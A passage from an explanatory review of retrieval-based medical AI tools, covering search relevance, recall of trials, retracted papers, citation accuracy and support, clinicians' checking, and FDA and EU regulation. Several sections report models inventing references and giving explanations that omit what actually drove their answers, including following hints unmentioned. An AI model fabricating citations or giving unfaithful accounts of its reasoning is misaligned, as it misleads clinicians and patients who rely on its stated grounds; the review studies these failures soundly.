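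Irrelevant passages waste space and can also mislead a model. One patient asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" Advil is a brand of the painkiller ibuprofen. The search returned several studies that had given adults a standard single dose of 400 mg, for example to compare two versions of the drug. Given these passages, GPT-4o answered that 400 mg was the safest dose, although the studies were not designed to find the safest dose. Another patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people. The search returned pages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character in its answer.

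Overall, retrieval did not improve the answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The answers also covered fewer of the essential statements, by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.4 points for GPT-4o.

These falls are less certain than the figures on relevance. A fall of six points is only 12 answers out of 200. Two experts judging the same statement also agreed only moderately on whether it was true, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). However, the same expert graded all four answers to a given question, which makes the comparison fairer. The study gives good evidence that this kind of retrieval failed to help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

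Irrelevant passages affected GPT-4o, the stronger model, less than Llama. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Irrelevant passages may well affect newer models even less, but a clinician who opens an irrelevant reference still wastes time, even if the statement citing it is correct.

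### Filtering the passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues then tested two fixes. The first was a filter that discards irrelevant passages before the model writes its answer. Neither model could do this well without further training. GPT-4o, for example, kept only 32% of the relevant passages. The researchers then trained Llama on the experts' judgements, after which it kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of what it kept was relevant. On the average question, this would cut 16 passages to about four, of which two or so would help.

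The second repair rewrites the query. The model first answers the question from memory, and the system then searches with that answer instead of the user's words. The answer contains the names of likely diagnoses and drugs, which the original question may lack. On MedQA questions, this raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, as judged by the trained filter rather than the experts. If the first answer is wrong, however, the search may return passages about the wrong disease, which could make the mistake look well supported.

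The two repairs worked best together. On five multiple-choice tests, the combination raised Llama's accuracy over no retrieval by up to 12.0 percentage points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, and by up to 8.2 on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same tests but did not improve on the other three, where it already scored between 86% and 93%. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried six numbers of passages and reported the best result. They also did not ask experts to grade the repaired system's free-text answers, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy lost on patients' questions the repairs would have restored.

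Both models date from 2024, and the system searched once, using MedCPT, an open-source tool trained on PubMed searches. Kim and colleagues chose this set-up because it was common in published research. Replacing MedCPT with a keyword method or a newer embedding model did not consistently improve the results. Kim and colleagues did not test agentic systems that search in several rounds, and the 22% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for current commercial products.

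### Do newer systems find the studies that experts would?

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tested newer systems on a harder task. They took 20 systematic reviews from two mid-2026 issues of the Cochrane Database. Each review lists the trials it included and excluded. They put each review's question to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, asking for individual studies and telling the chatbots not to use reviews or guidelines. They wrote three versions of each prompt, in which the user was a patient, a clinician or a researcher, and ran each version four times, for 720 responses in all.

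On average, a response found 39.2% of the studies in the Cochrane review. The chatbots differed widely, as the table shows. The last column gives the number of Cochrane studies that two runs of the same prompt shared, divided by the number that appeared in either.

| Chatbot | Studies per response | Share of these that were in the Cochrane review | Share of the review's studies found | Overlap between runs |
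|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 64.6% | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 69.0% | 17.3% | 0.56 |

Much of the difference comes from the length of the lists. The reviews included 22 studies on average, so a chatbot that names four cannot find most of them. Gemini's short lists were slightly more accurate than ChatGPT's. The user's role mattered less. With otherwise identical prompts, responses to clinicians contained 38.6% of the Cochrane studies and responses to researchers contained 42.8%.

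These results look much better than Kim's. Across all the chatbots, 61.9% of the studies listed were in the Cochrane review, whereas in Kim's study 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant. The two studies defined relevance differently, so the comparison is rough. Some of the other studies the chatbots listed may also have been useful. Cochrane's reviewers had considered and excluded 11.4% of all the studies listed, often because of the design or the exact treatment, and Liu and colleagues did not assess the remaining 26.7%. Older chatbots had done worse on this kind of task. In one earlier test that Liu and colleagues cite, ChatGPT found one of 24 trials and Bing found two.

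Larger trials were easier to find. The studies that turned up in at least one response had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for those that never did. After the researchers allowed for publication year, citations and open access, each doubling of a trial's size raised the odds of retrieval by 50%. Favoring large trials can be reasonable, since they usually give more precise estimates and count for more when reviewers combine results. But small trials may be the only evidence on a rare disease or an unusual group of patients, and a clinician who asks about such a patient needs them.

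The 39.2% figure is hard to apply to practice. A clinician would rarely forbid a system to use reviews, and a system that found the Cochrane review would get all 22 studies at once, so low recall matters most where no good recent review exists. However, the chatbots might have found fewer studies without help from reviews. Of Claude's 240 responses, 66 mentioned a Cochrane review, and 17 stated that Claude had used a review to find or check studies. The other chatbots mentioned none, but Liu and colleagues did not have their full search histories. The researchers also left out the slower "deep research" modes, which might have found more studies.

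### Does stronger evidence come first?

A relevant passage can still be weak evidence. Most of the older systems ignored this. In their 2024 review, Kell and colleagues found that only two of 79 studies had systems that ranked articles by strength of evidence, using clues such as publication type, journal and study design. The other systems treated a major guideline the same way as a letter to the editor. Ranking by strength of evidence improved accuracy in both studies that used it.

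Test scores may not reveal this weakness. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models released in 2024, giving them passages from PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, doctors' replies on a consultation website, and answers by members of the public on Yahoo Answers. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 86.4% on three multiple-choice tests without retrieval, 86.9% with PubMed, 86.5% with Yahoo Answers and 83.6% with the textbooks. On open questions, too, retrieval from any of the four collections usually changed the score by no more than a point or two.

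These results don't show that Yahoo Answers is as reliable as PubMed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues think the models make little use of what they retrieve. The tests probably also contribute, because a good source adds little when a model can already answer most of the questions from memory. The biggest improvement came on BioASQ, whose expected answers are based on PubMed papers. A high score therefore doesn't show that a product relies on good sources, so a hospital has to check the sources directly.

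Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, put 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence and examined all 4,979 references that came back, about 33 per answer. They could not confirm that any reference was fabricated, and most were recent and from high-impact journals, whose papers other researchers cite often. That is a good result, but a journal's prestige is a crude guide to a study's strength. Leading journals also publish editorials, letters and small early trials, and a sound national guideline may appear only on a public body's website.

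OpenEvidence's own labels have had the same limitation. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* describes a feature that marks references as highly relevant, from a top journal or new. None of these labels shows whether the source is a randomised trial or an expert's opinion. In July 2026, the company added EvidenceGrade, a label meant to provide this information. At the launch, OpenEvidence (2026) acknowledged that AI systems tend to gloss over differences between sources when they summarise several.

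A proper GRADE rating depends on a systematic search, and the whole process can take weeks or months. EvidenceGrade responds in seconds and can rate only the studies it has found. If it finds two trials in which a drug worked and misses three in which it did not, its rating will be too favourable. Even the best chatbot in Liu's study missed more than a third of the trials. iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* reports that OpenEvidence itself has listed incomplete searching among the feature's limits, along with the danger of counting several papers on the same patients as independent evidence. iatroX makes a competing product, so it has a reason to dwell on these limits, but the points are sound.

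A source's label helps the clinician who looks at it, but it doesn't show that the guideline influenced the model's answer more than the case report did. Researchers could test this by giving a system two passages that recommend different doses, one from a guideline and one from a letter, then swapping the doses and checking whether the answer still follows the guideline.

### Retracted and outdated papers

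A journal may retract, or withdraw, a published paper, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. Copies of the paper stay online and other papers keep citing it, so a search can easily return it. Some retracted papers have influenced medical practice. The most cited include Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study, which linked a childhood vaccine to autism, and an early study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19.

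Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any paper.

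The first two tasks are closer to what a clinician does, since few clinicians would think to ask whether a particular paper is still valid. The research tools stood out less on those tasks. SciSpace presented a retracted paper without a warning for 8 of the 15 topics, and ScienceOS and Consensus did so for 6. Of the general chatbots, Claude and Perplexity also did so for 6, and the others for 2 or 3. Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence separately, on the medical papers only. It did well on topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers when asked.

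These rates probably overstate how often a clinician would meet a retracted paper. The researchers built each prompt from the paper's own keywords, which made the paper more likely to come up than with an everyday question. Not every retraction overturns a finding. The journal republished one of the 15 papers, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, with a corrected analysis and broadly similar conclusions. The data also date from mid-2025, and several of the tools have changed since. Still, a tool that fails to flag some of the best-known retractions in science seems unlikely to flag obscure ones.

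A language model cannot reliably identify retracted papers from memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, without internet access, on 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. All the retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the answers were that the paper had not been retracted. The reason given was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that the models used only the text they were given. When a model did identify a retraction correctly, the reasons it gave were usually wrong.

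Models also don't mention retractions or serious concerns without being asked. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier experiment in which Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or had drawn serious concerns. They submitted each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or concerns.

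Citing retracted papers is nevertheless one of the easier problems to fix, because publishers and PubMed record retractions. A product could check every reference against those records before showing an answer, and remove or flag any retracted papers. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend this kind of check. It doesn't require a better language model, and a hospital could test it in an afternoon with a list of well-known retracted papers.

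Outdated guidance is harder to catch, because old documents aren't always bad. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* advises clinicians to be wary if an answer cites papers from 2011 and nothing from the last two years. This advice suits fast-moving fields but works less well for trials. The Cochrane studies that the chatbots found in Liu's experiment had a median publication year of 2014, and expert reviewers still considered them worth including in 2026.

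A guideline stops being safe to follow once its publisher replaces it, even if it is only two years old. Vector search is poorly suited to filtering out replaced guidelines. The old and new editions of a guideline on urinary infections, for example, share most of their wording, so they will score almost equally well against a question, and the scoring formula ignores dates. The developer has to remove the old edition from the collection or record that a newer one exists. Lotan's finding that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent is some reassurance, but a recent guideline can also have been replaced.

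### Licences and advertising

A system can cite only what it can find, and it may need a licence to read more than the abstracts in subscription journals. In February 2025, OpenEvidence announced a deal to receive everything that the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1990 (OpenEvidence, 2025). AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI 'that cannot hallucinate'* reported an expert's concern that relying on two journal groups could introduce bias. OpenEvidence's later deals with other publishers make this concern less pressing, but a specialist journal or foreign guideline outside these deals may still be at a disadvantage.

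The available data don't settle whether licensing skews the sources. Lotan and colleagues found that OpenEvidence's references were more concentrated in a few journals in some specialties than in others. Licensing could produce that pattern, but so could some specialties having only one or two dominant journals. In Liu's study of general chatbots, open access made no significant difference to whether the chatbots found a trial. That suggests paywalls don't hide many trials from a web search, although a chatbot that cites a paper may have retrieved only its abstract.

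Advertising funds OpenEvidence, and this creates a more serious conflict of interest. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) reports that targeted pharmaceutical advertising had pushed the company's annualized revenue past $100 million. Gizmodo, citing an NBC report, adds that the advertisers are often drug and medical device companies. A doctor may therefore see an advertisement for a drug while deciding whether to prescribe it. Ziegelstein (2026), in *Are Physicians Easy Prey?*, argues that drug companies are paying for influence at that moment. His article appeared on the website of EBSCO, which sells DynaMed, a competing reference work.

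An advertisement next to an answer may sway the clinician without changing the answer. It would be worse if advertisers could affect which studies the system retrieves, but the evidence so far concerns incentives and does not show that this happens. Researchers could look for this influence by comparing how often the system and independent guidelines recommend advertised drugs.

Companies can also try to influence the results without buying an advertisement. Precision AQ's *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug*, a marketing agency's pitch to drug makers, warns that a doctor's question may return a summary built around a competitor's three-year-old study because the platform has not yet indexed the drug maker's own trial. The agency has an interest in making this sound urgent, but drug makers do have a reason to make their trials easy for these systems to find. They also pay for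 many of the largest trials, and the chatbots in Liu's study found larger trials more readily. A search could therefore favour well-funded drugs even if nobody tampered with the ranking.

### Why search at all?

Despite results like Kim's, the main argument for using retrieval instead of relying on a strong model's memory is that medicine changes after training ends. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which six leading models did consistently badly on questions about newly approved drugs. Exam questions rarely depend on very recent approvals, so they understate the value of retrieval.

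Retrieval also gives the clinician real documents to open. In Kim's study, GPT-4o and Llama sometimes added references that were not among the retrieved passages. The researchers could not trace 13.3% of GPT-4o's added references and 77.2% of Llama's, and many of the untraceable ones had invented titles or authors. OpenEvidence had no confirmed fabrications among nearly 5,000 references. A real reference may still fail to support the sentence that cites it, but the clinician can check.

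Retrieval helped when the search found support for an essential statement and the model cited it. Llama's coverage of such statements rose from 50.5% without retrieval to 56.9% with it, and GPT-4o's rose from 68.2% to 71.7%. The losses came from statements for which the search found no support or the model did not cite the supporting passages. This is a reason to improve both the search and the collection it draws on.

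Developers can choose what goes into that collection. One of the older systems in Kell's review gave more relevant answers when its developers restricted it to trustworthy documents. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a Long COVID chatbot that draws every answer from eight guidance and consensus documents selected by experts. It can then add recent PubMed papers, registered trials, and GRADE-rated results from 74 randomised trials. The chatbot keeps these four kinds of source separate and labels each reference, so that a clinician can tell a consensus recommendation from an early finding. In an earlier study, members of the team found that a curated collection gave more appropriate answers than a PubMed search alone.

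There is little evidence that the newer design improves answers. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 50 questions, and their chatbot averaged 4.31 out of 5, a negligible difference from OpenEvidence's 4.27. Three of OpenEvidence's answers received the lowest possible mark on at least one measure, while none of the chatbot's did. The fixed core of guidance may prevent some bad failures, but three answers are too few to be confident.

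Curating a collection also takes continuing work. Clinicians helped decide which trials belonged in the Long COVID collection, and someone has to replace its eight core documents as the advice changes. The collection covers only Long COVID, but a family doctor may ask about a dozen conditions in one morning.

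## Can the clinician check the answer against its stated grounds?

Clinicians can often trace each sentence of an answer to a document listed in the references under it, and they may reasonably expect to. But a reference can fail in four ways, all of which look the same on the screen.

### Four ways a reference can fail

A cited source may not exist. A model asked about urinary infections might give a believable title, authors and journal for a trial of trimethoprim that nobody ever ran.

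A cited source may exist but not support the claim it is cited for. For example, an answer might state that three days of nitrofurantoin is enough and cite a paper that only measured how often bacteria resist the drug.

The source may support the sentence but concern other patients. Kell and colleagues give the example of a clinician asking what dose of flucloxacillin, a type of penicillin, to prescribe for a five-year-old. An answer that copied the adult dose from an excellent reference work would match its source but be wrong for the child.

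Finally, the system may have attached the source after forming the answer. Suppose a model recommends trimethoprim from memory and then searches for a paper that agrees. It will probably find one, and the paper may well support the sentence, but the search is unlikely to return the guideline that prefers nitrofurantoin. Some researchers deliberately build systems this way. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares three methods: the model writes citations along with the answer, adds them in a later step, or answers only from a fixed set of citations it is given.

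Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest checking whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. They argue that an ordinary list of citations often shows only that the sources exist. A citation added after the answer was written can pass all three checks, so detecting it takes a different kind of test.

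### Invented and garbled references

General chatbots used to invent references very often. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* cites a study of implant dentistry in which ChatGPT-4o invented 82.2% of its references and OpenEvidence invented none. Lotan's larger check of OpenEvidence had a similar result.

General chatbots have improved, but they still fabricate references. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into prompts and asked ChatGPT-5 for supporting references. Five medical students each ran every prompt, which produced 350 answers and 2,736 references. The team classed 7.13% of the references as fabricated. This may be slightly too high, because they counted every study missing from PubMed as fabricated, and PubMed doesn't index all real papers.

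Errors in the details were much more common. Only 49.34% of the references had the correct title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages and PubMed number, and only 28 of the 350 answers had a reference list with no errors. A wrong page number hardly matters to a clinician, but a PubMed number that is off by one digit can open a different article, and 37.28% of references had the wrong PubMed number. ChatGPT-5 also sometimes combined the titles of two similar studies.

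ChatGPT-5 could search the web, but Bernstein and colleagues did not record when it did. Their figures therefore describe what a user of the ordinary app would get but can't show how much retrieval helps. A product that copies each reference from a database record should make far fewer of these mistakes than a model that reconstructs the reference from memory.

How often a citation can be verified also depends on the type of source. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, researchers could fully verify about 62% of the journal articles that one version of GPT-5 cited, but only 36% of the books. Clinicians who rely on textbooks may want to be especially careful with page and chapter references.

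None of these checks tests whether the source supports the answer. Bernstein and colleagues note that their 49.34% is therefore an upper limit on the share of references a clinician could rely on.

### Measuring whether the source supports the statement

Citation support is whether a cited source states what the answer attributes to it. Researchers usually measure it in four steps. They split the answer into separate statements, pair each statement with the source cited for it, judge whether the source supports the statement, and report the share that passes:

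citation support = statements that their sources fully support / all statements checked.

The measured rate of support can depend on which statements the researcher counts. Suppose an answer makes ten clinical statements and cites sources for five, and the sources support all five. The support rate is 100% if the researcher counts only cited statements and 50% if the researcher counts them all. The second figure is more useful to a clinician, who may also act on the uncited statements.

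Results for whole answers look much worse than results for single statements. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported by its sources, and errors are independent, an answer with ten statements has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being fully supported. It would therefore be misleading to compare one study's results for statements with another's results for whole answers.

Many statements are only partly supported by their sources. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, give the example of a claim that four treatments reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, where the source covers only two of them. The benchmark's label was neutral, while the researchers' model chose partial agreement, and both seem defensible. But the citation doesn't help a clinician who is about to refer a patient for one of the missing treatments.

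Human judges often disagree about such cases. In the same study, three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 pairs of claims and abstracts on a five-point scale from strong contradiction to strong agreement, then discussed their differences and settled on a final rating for each pair. The annotators' first ratings matched the final ones in only 54, 57 and 69 cases respectively. Merging the scale into three categories (contradicts, neutral, supports) raised the matches to 73, 75 and 78. Because the annotators helped set the final ratings, these figures, if anything, overstate the accuracy of their first ratings. A difference of a few percentage points between two products may therefore mean very little.

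Most large studies now use an LLM judge because reading thousands of sources by hand is slow. In Jin's sample, a panel of three language models matched the final human rating in 74 cases on the five-point scale and 87 on the merged scale, more often than any individual annotator did. This is encouraging, but the models read only short abstracts, and it is harder to decide whether a 100-page guideline supports a sentence.

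### How well current models do

SourceCheckup, an early large audit published in 2025, checked whether the web sources that language models cited for medical questions supported their responses. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SourceCheckup's LLM judge found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported. Peng and Feng add that working links did not guarantee support, even for models that used retrieval.

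A stronger model doesn't necessarily fix this. Jin and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 under seven instructions for how to cite. GPT-5 made more claims, but the proportion that the cited article did not support was similar. At the same error rate, an answer with more claims contains more unsupported ones. The instructions had a strong effect, so a developer may be able to improve citations without changing the model.

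The most detailed recent figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who gave 14 models 222 questions based on four American guidelines covering heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. One language model wrote the questions and another selected the relevant guideline sections, so that all 14 models worked from the same text. Each had to attach a short word-for-word quote to every clinical claim.

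Software then checked that each quote appeared in the guideline. An LLM judge received only the question, the claim and its quotes, and assessed whether the quotes supported the whole claim. This is stricter than checking whether the guideline supports the claim somewhere, because it tests whether a clinician could confirm the claim from the quotes alone.

The table gives results for six of the models, as shares of all their clinical claims. For the last column, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes.

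| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quotes fully support | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 did very poorly in the third column, but it was not making things up, since its quotes supported at least part of 97.7% of its claims. Typically, the quote for a sentence like "give nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day if kidney function allows" named the drug but left out the dose or the condition. Longer claims explain some, but not all, of the gap between models. Better quotes were usually available in the same sections, so most of the problem seems fixable.

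Even so, a clinician using Claude Opus 5 in this set-up would have to open the guideline to confirm more than six claims in ten. After the search for better quotes, about 7% of GPT-5.4's claims and 15% of Claude Opus 5's still lacked full support. Some of those may be sensible inferences from the guideline, but the clinician could not quickly tell which.

The conditions were also unusually easy. Every question had an answer in one of four sound guidelines, and the models did not have to search the web. A system choosing among thousands of papers of mixed quality could easily do worse. However, Zhang and colleagues relied on prompting alone, and a commercial product can add a separate step that checks each claim before the clinician sees it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that does this by breaking an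 answer into single facts and comparing each with source passages.

People miscite papers too, so it would be unfair to demand perfect citations from these systems. Jin and colleagues ran their model over recent clinical guidelines and checked by hand 100 of the citations it flagged. A significant proportion were genuine errors, many of them about the effects of treatments. They checked only flagged citations, so this doesn't give an overall error rate for guidelines. Still, a clinician who traces a claim to a guideline can't assume that the guideline's own sources support it.

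### Is the displayed reasoning what produced the answer?

Many systems display an explanation as well as references. For example, the explanation might be that the model chose nitrofurantoin because the patient's kidney function is above the threshold. A clinician can check whether this reasoning is medically sound, and most research on explanations checks the same thing. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, experts list the steps needed to reach the right answer and count how many appear in the model's explanation.

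An explanation can score perfectly on that test without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model arrived at its answer. The model may have picked nitrofurantoin only because the drug often appears near the words "urinary infection" in its training data, then generated a textbook justification. That makes no difference for this patient, but it could matter a great deal if the next patient has failing kidneys and the model recommends the same drug with another plausible justification.

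Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a fact it relies on. If a model attributes its choice to good kidney function, they lower the kidney function in the question and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, kidney function was probably not the real reason. They can also add a hint at the answer and check whether the explanation mentions using it. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, reasoning models answering general questions often followed such hints without mentioning them.

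Some medical experiments bear on this indirectly. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, GPT-5 could answer some image-based questions without seeing the images, so any explanation of those answers that relied on the image would be suspect. Nourbakhsh found that replacing PubMed with Yahoo Answers barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the passages a model cites may have had little effect on its answer.

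References that don't exist are the clearest case, since a model can't have drawn its answer from them. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 beat the average score of senior residents on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references. It did this with both correct and incorrect answers. Its explanations were a better sign of whether an answer was right. They were usually of high quality for correct answers and often incomplete or inconsistent for wrong ones, although the researchers did not formally score the explanations for wrong answers.

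A bad explanation is a useful warning, but a good one is weak evidence about how the system will behave next time. For a single decision, it is probably safer to judge the explanation as an argument than to treat it as a record of what the software did.

### Do clinicians check?

People usually argue that references make an answer safe because the clinician can check the source, and this is partly true. A clinician who doubts a dose can follow the link, and if even a few users report a bad citation, the developer can fix it for everyone.

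But a reference helps a clinician catch an error only if they open it and notice the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians open the relevant source for one wrong statement in five, and spot the mismatch four times out of five when they do. They would catch 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of the errors, and most of the errors they missed would be ones where they never opened the source. Developers could measure how often clinicians open references by counting clicks in their logs, and a hospital should ask for that figure.

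Clinicians probably don't check the references often. An average OpenEvidence answer has about 33, so a clinician who opened them all in three minutes, which is longer than clinicians usually spend on a question, would have five or six seconds for each. Some sources are behind a paywall, and others are long guidelines in which the relevant sentence is hard to find.

Thorough checking takes much longer. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking model answers to background questions took 10 to 30 minutes per review for one set of reviews and 15 to 60 minutes for another. A clinician would need less time to check one answer, partly because three of the four models in the study gave no citations, but these times suggest that three minutes is too short to verify an answer with many separate claims.

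Clinicians can sensibly check only the surprising or dangerous parts of an answer. This works less well for the many questions outside their own specialty, and it misses errors that match what they already believed.

When checking is laborious, visible citations may even act as a cue to stop looking. Peng and Feng propose this as a hypothesis but offer no data. One result is consistent with it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), OpenEvidence's accuracy score relative to its rivals was 24.7 when experts saw only the text and 35.7 when they also saw the citations. The experts may have used the citations to confirm that the answers were right, or may simply have found them reassuring. The uncertainty ranges also overlap, so the difference could be partly chance.

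Putting the quote next to the sentence it supports, as in Zhang's experiment, seems the most promising fix because it cuts the check from minutes to seconds. But an accurate quote can still omit an exception in the following sentence, so the surrounding paragraph should also be easy to see. Researchers could test the design by planting errors in some answers and comparing how many clinicians catch them when given a plain link, a short quote or a full paragraph.

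### Why American law depends on checking

In the United States, whether a professional can check the answer also affects whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require evidence of safety before they go on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The current policy is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). As transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the law excludes software that meets all four of these criteria:

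1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's details, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

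A system that answers typed questions from guidelines and papers should meet the first two criteria, though one that interprets an uploaded heart tracing would fail the first. The third is less clear, because the FDA considers software that gives a specific instruction to be doing more than supporting the professional. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

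The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The professional should be able to identify the sources, including the date or version of a guideline, and see what patient information is missing or unknown. The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first. A list of 33 references that doesn't show which one matters would fit poorly with that advice.

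The exemption does not cover urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which is stronger under time pressure. A tool intended to guide treatment during a cardiac arrest would therefore be a device, even if its citations were good.

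The legal test is what the developer intends the software to make possible. The law doesn't set a minimum share of statements that sources must support, or require evidence that clinicians open those sources. Under the guidance, a developer may need to run usability tests, but the guidance is not binding and allows other approaches. This creates a rather odd incentive, because references help keep a product outside device regulation, where it does not need FDA review of whether those references support its answers.

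The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with a new version on January 29. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, analyzes the first version. It concludes that the guidance clarified some confusing points but kept many existing policies, and was not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

The FDA may write separate rules for generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. A lawyer it interviewed thinks most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" until the rules become clearer. On August 18, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they go on sale. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of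 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is only a discussion paper and does not change policy.

One idea in the paper is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. The FDA is considering benchmarks for this, but they would have all the weaknesses of exam scores unless they also tested whether the cited sources support the answers. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That position is hard to reconcile with an exemption that depends on the professional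 reviewing each recommendation.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no equivalent exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can review. Whether it covers a piece of software depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software that only performs a simple search, or gives general information not meant for individual patients, usually falls outside the rules. But if the manufacturer intends it to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or higher, and an outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. Good citations may help the manufacturer make its case in that assessment, but the software still has to go through it.

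Some developers have sought certification for their systems. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* describes Prof. Valmed, a subscription system that uses retrieval, as a certified medical product.

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also apply according to a product's intended purpose, and they don't exempt software whose recommendations a clinician can check. They follow older EU directives, which put much decision support software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can declare compliance themselves. A British hospital therefore can't assume from a product's legal status that anyone independent has compared its answers with their sources.

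## What does the system do when studies conflict or evidence is missing?

A clinician who asks whether to use spinal manipulation for headaches can find published support for more than one answer. Kell and colleagues show this with three documents from 2011. A guideline on chiropractic treatment concludes that manipulation improves migraine and cervicogenic headache, which is pain that starts in the neck. A systematic review of trials in cervicogenic headache calls its value uncertain, because the results were mixed and the only trial that accounted for placebo effects was not positive. A review of manual therapies for migraine concludes that researchers need more well-conducted trials to reach a firm answer.

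A poor answer would be "Yes, spinal manipulation improves migraine and cervicogenic headache", with a link to the guideline. The answer would pass a citation check because the guideline exists and supports the sentence, but the clinician would not learn that two reviews found the evidence inconclusive.

An acceptable answer would report that one guideline favours manipulation and two reviews are undecided. That is honest, but the clinician still has to work out which source to believe. A good answer might read:

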